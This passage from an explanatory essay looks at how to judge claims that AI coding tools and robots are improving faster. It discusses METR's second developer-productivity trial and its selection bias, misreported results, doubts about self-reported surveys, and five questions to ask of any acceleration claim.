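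This problem became much worse in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

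METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

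Leaving out tasks like these can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer keeps 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining 70 take 60 hours with AI, a measured saving of only 14%.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, used assumptions that deliberately favored large effects and got a speed-up of about 20%, far less than some programmers claim.

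People soon misreported the follow-up too. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the result for ten returning programmers and left out the confidence interval and METR's warning. Anyone who compared that figure with the 19% slowdown would have concluded that AI had gone from harmful to very helpful in a few months. That may be roughly right, but the two trials can't establish it.

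In another METR survey, published in May, people estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and, looking back, by 1.3 in March 2025 (METR, 2026). Programmers in METR's trial, which was running in March 2025, were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the 1.3 estimate. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

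Self-reports might still track change if people always exaggerated by the same factor. But the respondents gave both figures in the same survey, so the increase from 1.3 to 2 depends on how well they remembered the previous year. They also expected the increase to slow, with the figure reaching 2.5 by March 2027. Anthropic's staff polls need the same caution.

### What anecdotes are good for

A single success can disprove a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that no robot with two-fingered hands can turn a key in a lock, one honest film of such a robot doing it disproves the claim, even if the robot failed 99 times first. Failed attempts don't prove that a task is impossible, because the next robot might succeed. Films of first successes therefore help engineers judge which approaches are worth pursuing, as long as the makers disclose who controlled the robot.

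Users may also notice a change before researchers can measure it. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about AI coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026 he was describing a sudden change in what they could do. His account is more convincing than a lifelong enthusiast's because he had no obvious reason to contradict himself within four months. Anthropic's Claude Code was also bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. METR's experiment couldn't measure the change reliably, so METR relied partly on conversations with the participants when it judged that they had probably become faster.

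AI can suddenly become useful even when the technology improves steadily. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand, and instructing an AI and checking its work takes half an hour. If the AI fails, the programmer has to do the whole task by hand. Using the AI then takes 66 minutes on average if it succeeds 40% of the time, and 54 minutes if it succeeds 60% of the time. If the AI improved by the same amount every month, programmers would start using it in large numbers once its success rate passed 50%. They would be right to think that something important had changed, but it might not be the pace of progress.

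### Five questions to ask about a claim of acceleration

Anyone who claims that AI or robots are improving faster than before should be able to answer these questions:

- **Which measure?** "AI" is too vague. The claim should name a fixed set of tasks, such as folding four towels under written rules, and use the same tasks throughout.
- **Which scale?** The claim should say whether it counts minutes, percentage points or doublings.
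- **How many attempts?** The number should include failures and any attempts that somebody left out.
- **Who controlled the robot?** For software, the equivalent question is how much of the work people did or corrected.
- **Compared with what earlier period?** The claim needs at least two periods, and whoever makes it should have chosen the dividing line before seeing the data.

Suppose Figure repeated its test in unseen homes after one year and again after two, with the same chores and rules and nobody controlling the robot, and the success rate rose from 56% to 76% and then to 90%. The gain was 20 percentage points in the first year and 14 in the second, so progress slowed. But the failure rate fell from 44% to 24% and then to 10%, a cut of 45% followed by one of 58%, so progress sped up. Both descriptions are correct, and a headline writer could choose either. For a family deciding whether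 to trust the robot with its laundry, the failure rate is probably more useful because it determines how often somebody has to step in.
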